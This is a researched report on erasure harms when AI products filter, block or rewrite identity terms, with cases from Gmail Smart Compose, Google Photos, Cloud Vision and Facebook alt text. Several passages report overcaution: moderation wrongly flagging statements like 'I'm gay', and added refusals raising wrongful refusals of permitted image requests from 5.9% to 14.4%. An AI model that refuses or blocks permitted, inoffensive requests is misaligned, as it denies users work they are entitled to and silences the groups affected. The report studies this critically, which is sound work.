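# Blocking and rewriting AI outputs that mention identity groups, and the harm of erasure

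## What erasure means and how a product can act on identity terms

Companies that build AI products usually add steps to keep offensive text and images away from users, and many of those steps react to particular words. Some of these words are identity terms, such as "lesbian", "Muslim", "deaf" and "she", which name or imply membership of a social group. Blocking or rewriting whatever contains such a word may prevent an insult, but it may also keep the group out of everything the product writes or draws. Researchers call this harm erasure, which occurs when a system fails to recognise, mention or show a social group or things closely tied to its identity.

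Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short story about two women, married to each other, who open a bakery. The request is inoffensive, but its wording can still trigger an intervention at about six points, the earliest of which comes before the user types it.

### Where a word can trigger an intervention

Before training a language model, developers clean the very large collection of text it will learn from. A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that removes text at this stage. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter, which discards any text containing a word on a list of sexual vocabulary, regardless of context. If a list of this kind includes "lesbian", the filter removes wedding reports that use the word along with the pornography. The model then has less to draw on when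 it receives the bakery request.

Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the model acts on it, often without showing the change. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that ChatGPT rewrote requests before passing them to the image model, removing the names of public figures and adding specific attributes to people the user hadn't described. Early versions overdid this and sometimes added people to scenes that had none. If the user asks for a picture of the bakers, a rewriter could add details the user didn't request, or pass on "two women" and leave out their marriage.

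The model itself may then decline, which is a refusal. A guardrail is a separate moderation classifier, a model that scores or flags text as violating a content policy. It checks what goes into the main model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a much newer product, describes a chain of this sort, with a policy check before the request reaches the image model and a monitor that checks both the inputs and the finished picture. Because a guardrail assesses the whole text, a single word can affect the score without necessarily deciding the outcome.

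A blocklist is cruder. It is a fixed list of words, and the product blocks any text that contains one of them. In Microsoft's tool for cloud customers, each entry is an exact term or a pattern that can match several spellings. If "lesbian" is on the list, one line about a lesbian book club is enough to block the whole bakery story.

The last possibility is substitution, where software swaps the word for a neutral one. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images whose makers replaced named entities with generic labels, so that an actor's name became "actor". If software replaces "wife" with "partner" in the same way, the plot of the story stays the same, but most readers will take the two partners who run a bakery for business partners.

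These steps are hard to tell apart from the outside. A user who receives a story about two friends cannot know whether it resulted from the training data, a rewriter or a substitution rule.

### Why the harm falls on a group

The user loses little when the story fails, perhaps a minute spent rewording, so an account of the harm has to consider more than that one person. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a distinction in earlier work between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when members of a group unfairly lose access to an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a home. Representational harm occurs when a system's outputs affect how people understand and regard a group, which in turn affects the group's standing in society.

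They study image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs, and identify four types of representational harm. Reifying a social group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. Software that sorts every face into "man" or "woman", for example, relies on the assumption that gender is visible and that there are only two genders. Stereotyping means applying an over-general belief about a group, as when a system tags female doctors "nurse". Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect, as when a system tags a religious group's wedding clothes "costume". Erasing occurs when the system fails to apply correct tags for a group or for things tied to its identity. For example, a tagger erases Judaism if it has tags for Christian objects but none for a menorah.

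In one of their examples of erasure, a system tags a photograph of women suffragists on the march "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are accurate and leave no one out, but they omit the reason the women were marching. Replacing "wife" with "partner" has much the same effect.

Katzman and colleagues also discuss denying people the chance to identify themselves, as when a system assigns someone a gender from a photograph without asking. They class this as a harm to the individual that can lead to any of the four group harms when it becomes a pattern. Wang and colleagues, who apply the same taxonomy to captions, count it as a fifth type of representational harm.

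The group harms, in contrast, reach every member, including people who never use the product. One failed story changes nobody's mind, but a filter applies the same rule to every request. Readers who never asked for a story about two women married to each other then read many stories in which such couples do not exist, and women in those marriages live among these readers.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, ground this idea in political theory. They use the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", under which social arrangements should let all adults deal with one another as peers. Shared norms can violate this standard by attributing too much difference to a group, or by failing to acknowledge what is distinctive about it. A blocklist that classes "lesbian" as obscene arguably does both.

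The standard also rules out complaints when satisfying them would subordinate someone else, such as a white supremacist's complaint that living alongside other races injures their self-esteem. Engelmann and Susser do not consider accuracy a sufficient defence. They cite image searches for "doctor" that returned mostly men. Those results were more or less accurate at the time, but they could still help keep a hierarchy in place.

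### Three meanings of erasure

Writers on the subject use "erasure" for at least three situations, and a product can fix one while leaving the others alone.

In the plainest form of erasure, the group never appears. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) uses "erasure" for people, attributes or artifacts that are systematically absent or under-represented. Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, asked which stories generative tools tend to tell. According to the summary of that study in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024), essentially all the couples in love stories from four systems were straight. A model's tendencies can cause this kind of erasure even when no filter blocks anything.

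A product can also let a group appear, but only in approved ways. It might present the two bakers as close friends, or allow the word "lesbian" only in a paragraph about discrimination. Engelmann and Susser use "erasure" only for something close to this, the portrayal of a group through a dominant group's symbols until the portrayed group loses its distinctiveness. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) counts the claim that bisexuality is not real as erasing, even though the claim names the group, because it makes the range of sexualities look simpler than it is.

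Erasure can also mean that members of a group cannot speak about themselves. Moderation systems have often wrongly flagged the statement "I'm gay", which Proebsting and colleagues attribute to how often such identity terms appear in negative contexts online. Because these are the user's own words, the user loses the ability to speak as well as visibility. Adding gay characters to generated stories would not restore that ability.

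All three are absences of some kind, which makes them hard to prove. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling text), Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that establishing an absence requires having in mind a better version in which the missing thing is present. They define erasure in six parts, as a de-emphasis of some target, in an object of analysis that ought to reflect certain base knowledge, compared with an alternative that does less to reproduce a set of undesirable background conditions.

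The bakery story fits this fairly easily. The target is the women's marriage, and the object of analysis is the finished text. The base knowledge includes the user's request, which mentioned the marriage. The background condition might be a long habit of describing such couples as friends or housemates. The alternative is a story that calls the two women wives, and the de-emphasis comes from calling them "friends".

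The case would be much weaker if the user had asked only for a story about two bakers. It would then depend on looking at many stories and deciding how many of the couples in them should be women, and the definition doesn't give that number. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers and found that they rarely spelled out the better alternative. They single out a study that compared how often a model names a country with that country's share of the world's English speakers, because it is unclear why population should be the standard. The choice of standard is also unclear when counting couples in love stories.

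### False positives and averages

Wrongly blocked texts are easier to count than missing characters. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that a filter flags. Proebsting and colleagues write the rate for a group *i* as P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, I = i], where Y is the correct label (0 for acceptable), Ŷ is the filter's verdict (1 for flagged), and I is the group that the text concerns.

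An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A filter checks 1,000 stories about straight couples and 1,000 about same-sex couples.

| | Straight couples | Same-sex couples |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that break the policy | 100 | 20 |
| Acceptable stories | 900 | 980 |
| Stories the filter flags | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptable stories among those flags | 10 | 85 |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 8.7% |

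The filter flags a tenth of each group's stories, so a company that compares only flag rates will find no difference. Yet acceptable stories about same-sex couples are almost eight times as likely to be flagged as other acceptable stories. The overall false positive rate is 5.1% in this example, but it would be about 1.1% in real traffic, where far fewer stories would be about same-sex couples. To show how much more often a group's acceptable stories are flagged, Proebsting and colleagues divide each group's false positive rate by the overall rate. This report uses that measure as the suppression ratio.

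A filter can treat group names almost equally and still remove acceptable text about one group more often. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM, used as a hate speech classifier, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the test changed only the group named in a sentence, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 0.2 to 7.8. Much of the gap therefore came from how the sentences were worded, which the paper interprets as over-policing of the way group members talk among themselves. A developer who tests a filter only by swapping group names could miss that part of the gap and judge the filter nearly fair.

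### Which mistake is worse

A user can take a screenshot of an offensive output, a newspaper can print it, and an engineer can trace it to a component and a date. A missing output can't be captured this way, and someone who got a story about two friends may never suspect that the product could have written a different one.

Published tests can have the same slant. OpenAI reports that the main model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 let an unsafe picture through on 1.09% of test prompts. Every prompt in that test was an attempt to get a picture that breaks the rules, so the result doesn't show how often the product refuses harmless requests.

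OpenAI (2025) measured both mistakes in an earlier test of GPT-4o's image generator. The company turned thousands of adversarial conversations into an automatic evaluation, then ran it with blocking filters alone and again with the chat model's refusals added. Adding refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals of permitted requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. The conversations came from people trying to break the system, so the rates would probably differ for ordinary users, but the trade-off is clear enough.

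Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on whom each kind of error harms. Proebsting and colleagues, who focus on lost speech, accept that generative systems produce hateful, violent and sexual material and that some filtering is necessary. They also acknowledge the worry that weak moderation lets hate speech drive marginalised users off a platform. A filter may silence the same people it protects. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice can depend on the setting, since a social network might drop a risky label that a description tool for blind users should keep.

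A better classifier would ease the dispute, but current ones are not accurate enough to settle it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested fully automatic removal of tweets in several languages. In every language, automatic removal either took down large amounts of non-hateful material or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. Much of the difficulty came from tweets that were profane or aggressive but did not attack a protected group.

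Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences from the web. The students could also describe the harm that keeping or removing a sentence might cause. They agreed on removal 85% of the time. Their reasons conflicted for text about sex work, where 41 sentences were candidates for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 were worth keeping because sex workers would otherwise lose visibility. Some of the sentences in both groups were similar advertisements. Two students' judgments don't represent public opinion.

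## Gmail's removal of "him" and "her" from its suggestions

A program that predicts text can avoid getting someone's gender wrong by never guessing it. Google did this in 2018 with Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests ways to finish a sentence as the user types. This is milder than a filter that blocks a whole story, since users could still type any pronoun they liked. Google's staff explained the rule to reporters and in a technical paper, so their reasoning is easier to follow than in most such cases.

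The problem came to light in January 2018, four months before the public launch, when a research scientist at the company typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Gmail's product manager, Paul Lambert, described the incident to Reuters that November, in an interview published in Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’ from its new AI*. About 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none proved unbiased or worthwhile. The team then banned gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The ban also covered Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers to messages.

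Lambert said the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would suggest something. The feature was assisting with 11% of all messages sent from Gmail.com, so even a small share is a lot of email. Lambert called gender a "big, big thing" to get wrong. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, told Reuters, "The only reliable technique we have is to be conservative." LinkedIn said it avoided gendered pronouns in its own reply tool for much the same reason. The interviews include no detail about the failed workarounds, so outsiders can't judge how close any of them came to working.

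### Why the model suggested "him"

In *Smart Compose*, Wu (2018) describes a model that predicts the next words from what the user has typed so far, the subject line and any email the user is answering. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) give a fuller account in *Gmail Smart Compose*. They had about 8 billion English messages and trained the model to give the highest possible probability to the words people had written. If people who mention an investor more often go on to write "him", the model learns to rank "him" higher. When the testers typed "nurse" instead, the system offered "her".

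The next step, choosing which suggestion to show, turns a tendency in the data into something close to a rule. The software builds candidate phrases one word at a time and keeps the few with the highest scores. The user sees only the top-scoring phrase, and only if its score passes a threshold. Suppose that 60% of the relevant emails continue with "him" and 40% with "her". A model that had learned those proportions perfectly would still offer "him" every time. The suggestions would never refer to an investor as a woman, even though 40% of the investors in the emails were women.

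The model also had little information to correct the guess. Before training, the engineers replaced personal names with generic markers, so the model could not learn that "Maria" usually goes with "her". It took in the subject line and the previous email only as averages of their words, which loses the word order. Nobody on the project could read the training emails to see what the model had picked up from them.

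Banning the pronouns avoids these problems. As the software searches for candidate phrases, it can drop words that are offensive or that the company doesn't want for other reasons. English has only about eight common gendered pronouns, from "he" to "herself", so blocking a short list of words guarantees that none of them appears, whatever the model has learned. An engineer can verify this without reading anyone's email.

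It is unclear what a balanced prediction would be. If the software picked "him" or "her" at random, it would choose the wrong pronoun for about half of all investors. Matching the real share of women would require a separate figure for every occupation in each country, and each prediction would still be a guess about an individual. After a fix for "investor", other terms such as "plumber" and "my boss" would still need separate tests.

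### Who gains and who loses

*I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a bad suggestion can do harm both when the user reads it and when the user sends it to someone else. Gmail's ban on suggesting "him" and "her" prevents both. The harm after sending matters too, because the person with the most at stake is often the investor being written about, who never sees the suggestion and can't correct it. A hurried user accepts "him", and a colleague turns up expecting a man. The ban also protects people for whom "him" and "her" are both wrong.

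The rule inconveniences users who know the gender of the person they are writing about. Someone who mentions "my sister" still isn't offered "her". Chen and colleagues trained a small personal model on each user's sent mail, which might have learned some of that user's habits, but the rule removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. Users usually have to type only a few extra characters, but they type more when the pronoun is in the middle of a longer phrase, because the rule removes the whole phrase.

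The ban hardly counts as erasure, because it treats "him" and "her" alike and the finished email contains whichever one the user types. Liu and colleagues' proposed definition also requires a better alternative for comparison, and the earlier system was hardly better, since it left women investors out of its suggestions. But the ban covered only pronouns, so it did not address gendered nouns. At the time, predictive keyboards from Google and Apple were still completing "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman".

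The ban covered gendered pronouns and so seemed to leave "they" available, but a model trained on past emails would offer "them" for a single investor only if enough people had written that way. Newer pronouns such as "xe" were unlikely to be suggested even without the ban, because the English model's vocabulary consisted of the 50,000 most frequent words. The ban spared people who use "they" or newer pronouns a wrong "him" or "her", but the software was still unlikely to offer the right word.

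### Offering both forms

Google chose another remedy for its translation service. On December 6, 2018, little more than a week after the Reuters interviews appeared, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced that the website would show both a feminine and a masculine version of some translations. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" now produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The change covered phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English, and single words such as "surgeon" translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

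Showing both gendered translations took much more work than a ban. The first version had to detect that a query was gender-neutral, generate two translations and compare them. Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reported that when Google extended the method to more languages, it failed to show both forms for up to 40% of eligible queries, often because the two translations differed in more than gender. The replacement starts with a single translation. If that translation has added a gender, a second model rewrites it with the other gender, and a final step checks that nothing else has changed.

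Johnson measured how much each method reduced the rate at which the service chose a gender that the source text had not specified. For Turkish into English, the old method reduced it by 60% and the new one by 95%. The new method reduced it by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

Smart Compose had less room to offer both pronouns. It shows one suggestion in the middle of a sentence, and Google required 90% of its responses to arrive within 60 milliseconds. A second version would also give the user more to read, and Robertson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the time people spent evaluating suggestions sometimes cancelled out the time they saved on typing. Offering both would work better with reply buttons, since email services show several at once, though "I hope he likes it" and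 "I hope she likes it" would use two buttons for the same answer.

Offering only masculine and feminine options also excludes anyone who is neither "he" nor "she". Kuczmarski wrote that Google was thinking about non-binary gender but had left it out of the launch, and the 2020 rewriting model learned only to swap masculine and feminine forms. Gmail's ban did better on this point because it kept gendered pronouns out of the suggestions altogether.

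### What people think of gendered suggestions

Lambert's team assumed that a wrong pronoun would offend people, and Robertson and colleagues tested something close to that assumption. They first interviewed 15 employees of a large North American technology company, including engineers, designers and marketers, about suggestions that might cause trouble. One employee called it "problematic" to assume someone's gender. They then wrote 132 pairs of emails and replies in seven categories, one of them gender-assuming replies. In one pair, the sender is going to the doctor's office and the reply is "Let me know what he says."

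A group of 259 people, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, gave 9,504 ratings of how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the replies were. They also said whether they would send each reply unchanged, and could rewrite it and explain why. They generally rated replies that assumed someone's gender higher than confusing, impolite, unprofessional or emotionally jarring ones, and were more willing to send them unchanged.

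However, judges raised concerns about assumed gender in more than 80 of the 1,885 explanations they gave across all categories. One judge changed "she" to "they" because the gender was unknown, and another asked how the writer could know. A company that counted only clicks would probably have missed these concerns, since many people will send a reply that a minority finds objectionable. Nobody asked the doctors whether they objected, and the study can't show how often the objection arises in ordinary email, where people pay less attention than in a paid rating task.

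Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *One-Size-Fits-All*, asked more broadly whether a fair system should give everyone the same suggestions or adapt them to the people involved. They ran five case studies, changing the names, parental terms, countries, dialect or informal style in short messages. They first tested the messages on three reply systems, two of which were in use in messaging products. Only one of the three produced gendered pronouns or words such as "man". Some messages got no suggestions, and this happened with the vast majority of country names. This treats users less evenly than Gmail's removal of pronouns does, because someone writing about a trip home to one country may get help that someone from another country doesn't.

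The researchers then showed pairs of replies to 491 judges in the United States. Each pair had a plain reply and a version that differed in one respect, such as an added pronoun. Judges chose the one they would use, rewrote unusable replies, and said whether suggestions should never, sometimes or always adapt to that feature. Judges were more willing to see replies adapt to a writer's style than to a name. On dialect, about as many judges answered "never" as "always". The 14 judges who spoke African American English were more likely than the others to want at least some adaptation, but the group is very small.

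People also disagreed about whether a system should guess gender from a name. About 39% of the judges in that case study said it should never do so, and they were 7.6 times more likely than the rest to say that replies should never vary with names. Yet in the case study on parental terms, judges favoured the stereotypical pronouns for "Michael" and "Jennifer" 41.1% of the time, almost as often as for words like "Mom" and "Dad" (43.9%). Using "they" did not resolve the disagreement, because some judges found it incoherent or ungrammatical for one person.

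Some of the answers support Google's decision, because judges often preferred no suggestion to a bad one. When they found a reply unusable because it presumed a parental relationship, they wanted the system to hide it 80.7% of the time. Other answers support less drastic measures than a ban. One judge proposed a menu of "him", "her" and "them", and several thought a reply could safely reuse a pronoun the sender had already used for the same person.

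Reusing a pronoun seems the most sensible of these ideas, since it adds no assumption. But it requires software to work out whom each pronoun refers to, which was an obstacle in 2018. Agolo, a startup that summarised business documents, told Reuters that its system could not reliably match pronouns to names in some documents. The tools have improved. In a 2026 study of short animal stories, one tool matched hand-labelled pronouns with an average accuracy score of 0.95 out of 1, although a long email thread about several people is a harder test.

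### Neutral wording in newer assistants

Writing assistants now produce far more text than Smart Compose did. In January 2026, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, everyone got access to Help Me Write, which can draft an email from scratch, and Suggested Replies replaced Smart Replies. 9to5Google (2026) describes the new replies as matching the user's tone and gives the example of an aunt who asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie. It is unclear whether the 2018 ban still applies to any of these tools. If it did, it would be much more awkward than when Gmail was only completing half a sentence, because a whole email to a cousin about the aunt would have to keep repeating "your aunt" to avoid "she".

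Other assistants still make the kind of guess that Google wanted to prevent. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) used 70,000 professional scenarios with ambiguous pronouns to test the model that writes summaries on Apple devices. The summaries assigned the pronoun to a particular profession 77% of the time, and 67% of those choices, or about half of all scenarios, followed gender stereotypes. As AppleInsider noted, the researchers used developer tools and deliberately ambiguous text, so the rate in everyday notifications is probably lower.

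Language models often avoid gender when they write fiction. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models the opening of a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. They collected 23,800 stories and recorded the pronouns used for the animal. An earlier survey had given 1,327 people a nearly identical opening.

| Pronouns for the animal | People | Models |
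|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 39.9% | 40.6% |
| Feminine | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| Neutral or none | 46.7% | 57.2% |

The models made animals gender-neutral more often than people did, almost entirely by making fewer of them female. The share of male animals hardly changed. Among animals with a gender, about 75% were male in the human stories and 95% in the models' stories. "They" for a single animal appeared twice in the whole collection, compared with about 3% of the human responses. The comparison is imperfect, since the survey used only the river and drew its respondents from readers of one data journalism site, but those limits are unlikely to explain a sixfold drop in female characters.

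In a University of Washington (2026) article about the study, Walsh hypothesized that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid bias when gender is ambiguous. Outsiders can't confirm this because they can't see how the companies trained most of these models. The models also differed widely. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while Olmo, an open model, made 12% male and left 85% neutral.

Gmail's ban avoided this problem because it covered both "him" and "her". A model that avoids "she" more than "he" writes mostly about men and people of no stated gender, which is worse for women than either people's usual use of pronouns or a total ban. Readers of a story also can't add the missing pronoun, as the writer of an email can.

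Finkley and colleagues recommend spreading genders more equally across characters instead of avoiding them. This is sound advice for an invented bear, because the bear has no actual gender to get wrong and a developer could easily make half the bears female. But the investor in the email is a real person, and Gmail would still be guessing her gender even if it suggested "him" and "her" equally often.

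## Labels for people in photographs

Photo software labels people by how they look, and its mistakes can be far more insulting than a wrong pronoun. In May 2015 Google released Photos, an app that labels pictures so that users can search for things like "dog" or "beach". Soon afterwards a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that the app had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a comparison with a long racist history. According to WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), Google apologised, stopped applying the label and said it was working on "longer-term fixes".

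### What Google blocked

More than two years after the incident, WIRED tested the app with 40,000 images that included many animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked, and capuchin monkeys turned up as long as the search left out the word "monkey", so the block applied to particular words, not all primates.

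By 2023 the block appeared to be wider. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a test with 44 images in which Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and no longer found baboons or orangutans. Apple's photo app also failed on most primates, although a search for "gorilla" found a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word was printed on it. Apple declined to comment. Both apps could still find lemurs, which look much less like people.

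Google said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded the company's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to search for gorillas, and that at Google's scale even very rare errors will happen to someone. WIRED reported that the app had 500 million users. If each user had 1,000 photographs and the software labelled people as gorillas in one of every ten million, it would make that insulting mistake in 50,000 photographs.

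It is unclear whether the block found in 2023 still exists in either version of Google's photo search. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search tool that uses its Gemini models, and later built the older search into it for simple queries such as "dogs". In March 2026, Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* reported that Google would offer users a switch back to the classic version.

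### The error behind the label

Blocking "gorilla" is easier to defend than blocking "lesbian" or "Muslim" because "gorilla" is not an identity term. The block removes no group's name from the search, and it mostly disadvantages people with photographs from the zoo.

But a blocklist acts only on the label, after the software has already misclassified a person as an animal. Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. A blocklist fixes neither problem. If "gorilla" is blocked, the software may give the same photograph another wrong label, or none, and a search for "people" may then miss it. Katzman and colleagues say that a tagger erases Muslims if it fails to apply "person" to people wearing hijabs. By the same reasoning, a tagger that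 fails to apply "person" to Black people erases them, even if it never applies an insulting label.

The New York Times reported that, years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company fixed the problem before users got the feature. Google said it had improved its technology by working with experts and using more diverse images.

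Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but did not want to risk another scandal. The newspaper's test of Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture, supports his view. When shown a gorilla, Lens found photographs of other gorillas but did not name the animal. Leaving the block in place prevents anyone outside the company from checking whether the repair worked. Alciné told the newspaper he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

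WIRED also searched for people in a collection of more than 10,000 images from facial recognition research. "African american" returned a picture of grazing antelope, and "Black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of women of any race. Only "afro" and "African" seemed to find people with darker skin, and not reliably. Google may have deliberately kept race out of the search, or the software may never have learned these terms. Either way, the search failed users looking for pictures of Black women, and this failure was closer to erasure than any effect of the gorilla block.

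### "Person" instead of "woman"

The black-and-white photographs were at least correctly sorted by gender. In February 2020 Google dropped gender labels from a different product, Cloud Vision, which developers at other companies use to label images. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020) reported that the service would replace "man" and "woman" with "person". A Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the company wanted to follow its own principle of avoiding unfair bias.

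A 2019 study from the University of Colorado Boulder, which Biometric Update mentioned alongside the announcement, provided evidence for the first of these reasons. It tested commercial services on more than 2,000 Instagram images found through hashtags such as #transman and #nonbinary. The services misclassified trans men about 30% of the time and non-binary people every time. More training data might reduce the errors for trans men, but it cannot help non-binary people if the only labels are "man" and "woman".

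*Google's AI Is Replacing Gender Tags of 'Man' and 'Woman' With 'Person'*, an article on the photography website Fstoppers, called the change "politically correct". A more practical complaint is that the old labels were right for most people and useful to anyone searching a large picture archive.

Developers who wanted gender labels could also get them elsewhere. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) noted that Amazon's service still predicted "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021, and that Microsoft's captions appeared to mention gender only in some cases. Google's decision therefore changed the labels one supplier offered, but probably had a smaller effect on how many photographs got a gender label.

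### One photograph, conflicting remedies

Katzman and colleagues argue that a remedy for one representational harm can cause another. Removing gender labels is the simplest way to stop software from reifying gender, or treating it as fixed, but this conflicts with the simplest way to stop it from erasing women, which is to keep those labels and apply them correctly.

Suppose a hospital posts a photograph of a surgeon, a woman with short hair. Software might label it in any of these ways:

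| Labels | Effect |
|---|---|
| "woman", "surgeon" | Correct, but implies that gender is visible |
| "man", "surgeon" | Misgenders her and hides a woman surgeon |
| "woman", "nurse" | Stereotypes her |
| "person", "surgeon" | Avoids misgendering her, but leaves out that she is a woman |
| "person", "nurse" | Gets her job wrong and conceals a possible reason |

Even the correct labels in the top row are a problem, because the software inferred "woman" from her face, body or clothes, and the same method will misgender someone else. Katzman and colleagues even list apparently perfect gender labelling as a sign of reification, since not everyone's gender can be determined from their appearance. The opposite mistake, labelling her "man", is realistic. Katzman and colleagues cite studies in which software often labelled women on snowboards as men.

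Labeling the surgeon "person" avoids both mistakes. It may also protect some people from worse harm, because a label that makes a group more visible can expose its members to surveillance, violence or job loss. But readers who picture surgeons as men will keep doing so, and an editor who searches the archive for women surgeons won't find her.

The bottom row is the most awkward for anyone checking the software. Removing a label from the output does not necessarily remove the concept from the model, which may still associate long hair or a narrow face with nursing. In an invented example, the software processes 200 photographs of doctors, half of them women, and labels 30 women and five men "nurse". While it also prints correct gender labels, anyone can see the gap. Once "person" replaces those gender labels, the output shows 35 nurses among 200 people but does not show that most of the 35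 are women.

An auditor can still find the gap, but needs another source for the gender of the people in the photographs. When Wang and colleagues measured harms in image captions, they used an earlier project's annotations of the perceived gender (male or female) and skin tone of the largest person in each picture. So they had to use the kind of guess that Google had removed from its product. Asking the people in the photographs would be better, but that is rarely possible with millions of images from the web.

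The same conflict arises with other labels. A company that removes the names of religious objects so that its software can't misapply them also removes the religion from its descriptions. Evening out the labels given to Black and white football players to avoid stereotypes can obscure how race has affected the players' lives. Katzman and colleagues don't offer a general rule for choosing between these harms, but blind users have the most obvious claim to the labels.

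### Facebook's blocklist and two museums

Blind people often read the web with a screen reader, software that speaks text aloud. For pictures, it relies on alt text, a written description attached to the image, which people who post pictures seldom write. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that only 0.1% of images on Twitter had alt text in 2019.

Facebook began generating descriptions of photographs automatically in 2016. Hanley and colleagues reconstructed its policy from the company's research paper, its website and press coverage, without testing the system itself. To decide what the software should mention, Facebook had 30 people go through 200,000 random photographs and pick three to ten prominent things in each. It then removed 103 of the 200 most frequent concepts, leaving 97. Besides concepts unrelated to identity, such as "landmark", which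 is hard for software to learn, it removed "woman", "man", "girl" and "boy".

The software never used a blocked word, however high its confidence. It used other words only if its confidence passed a threshold, usually about 80% but as high as 98% for a few sensitive concepts. A company representative suggested that race might appear if the confidence was high enough. Facebook thus seems to have thought that software could identify race correctly with enough confidence but should not state gender at all.

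Facebook's project lead summarized the policy as "no data is better than bad data". The company justified this caution by saying that gender is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph can show. It also worried that blind users, who can't check a label against the picture, might rely on a wrong label and make an embarrassing comment about a friend's photograph. Its researchers cited the gorilla incident as an example of what could go wrong.

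Many of the intended users disagreed. Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the tool "famously useless in the blind community". In a 2017 exhibition, the artist Lior Zalmanson showed how it described famous photographs. It captioned the picture of President Kennedy in his car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, "Ten people, car." That caption was uninformative because the software could not detect what made the picture important, not because of the blocklist. But the gender rule would have kept the word "women" out of the caption for a photograph of women marching for the vote, even if the software had recognised every marcher as a woman.

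Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's policy with the written guidelines of two American museums, whose staff describe each work by hand.

| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt, New York | Museum of Contemporary Art, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Possible at high confidence | Visible skin tone; ethnicity if known and verified | Visible skin tone; race if obvious and known |
| Gender | Never | If "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | If "clearly evident and verifiable" |
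| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | From "baby" to "older person" | From "baby" to "older person" |
| Disability | No stated policy | Physical disabilities | No stated policy |

Cooper Hewitt starts from the principle that blind visitors should get whatever sighted visitors can see, and warns that an instinct for political correctness tends to remove information. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, distinguishes skin colour, which people can see, from ethnicity, which they infer. He doesn't think every description should mention a wheelchair, but he calls it "implicit censorship" when writers leave it out because the subject is difficult.

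Scale explains part of the difference. Facebook users uploaded about 350 million images a day, while the Chicago museum had a collection of 2,500 pieces and staff who could look things up. Yet a curator can misgender someone too, and Hanley and colleagues argue that better software would not solve the problem. A word may be wrong, it may name something that no photograph can show, or it may be irrelevant to the picture. Software could probably recognise a wheelchair reliably, and almost everyone agrees on what one is. Mentioning it in a photograph of a birthday party could still draw attention to an irrelevant disability, whereas a description of a protest about access to public transport would be incomplete without it.

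I think that is the most useful part of their analysis, because companies tend to answer all three worries with a higher confidence threshold. 

A threshold can reduce the number of wrong words, but it can't tell a birthday party from a protest.

### What blind people from marginalised groups want

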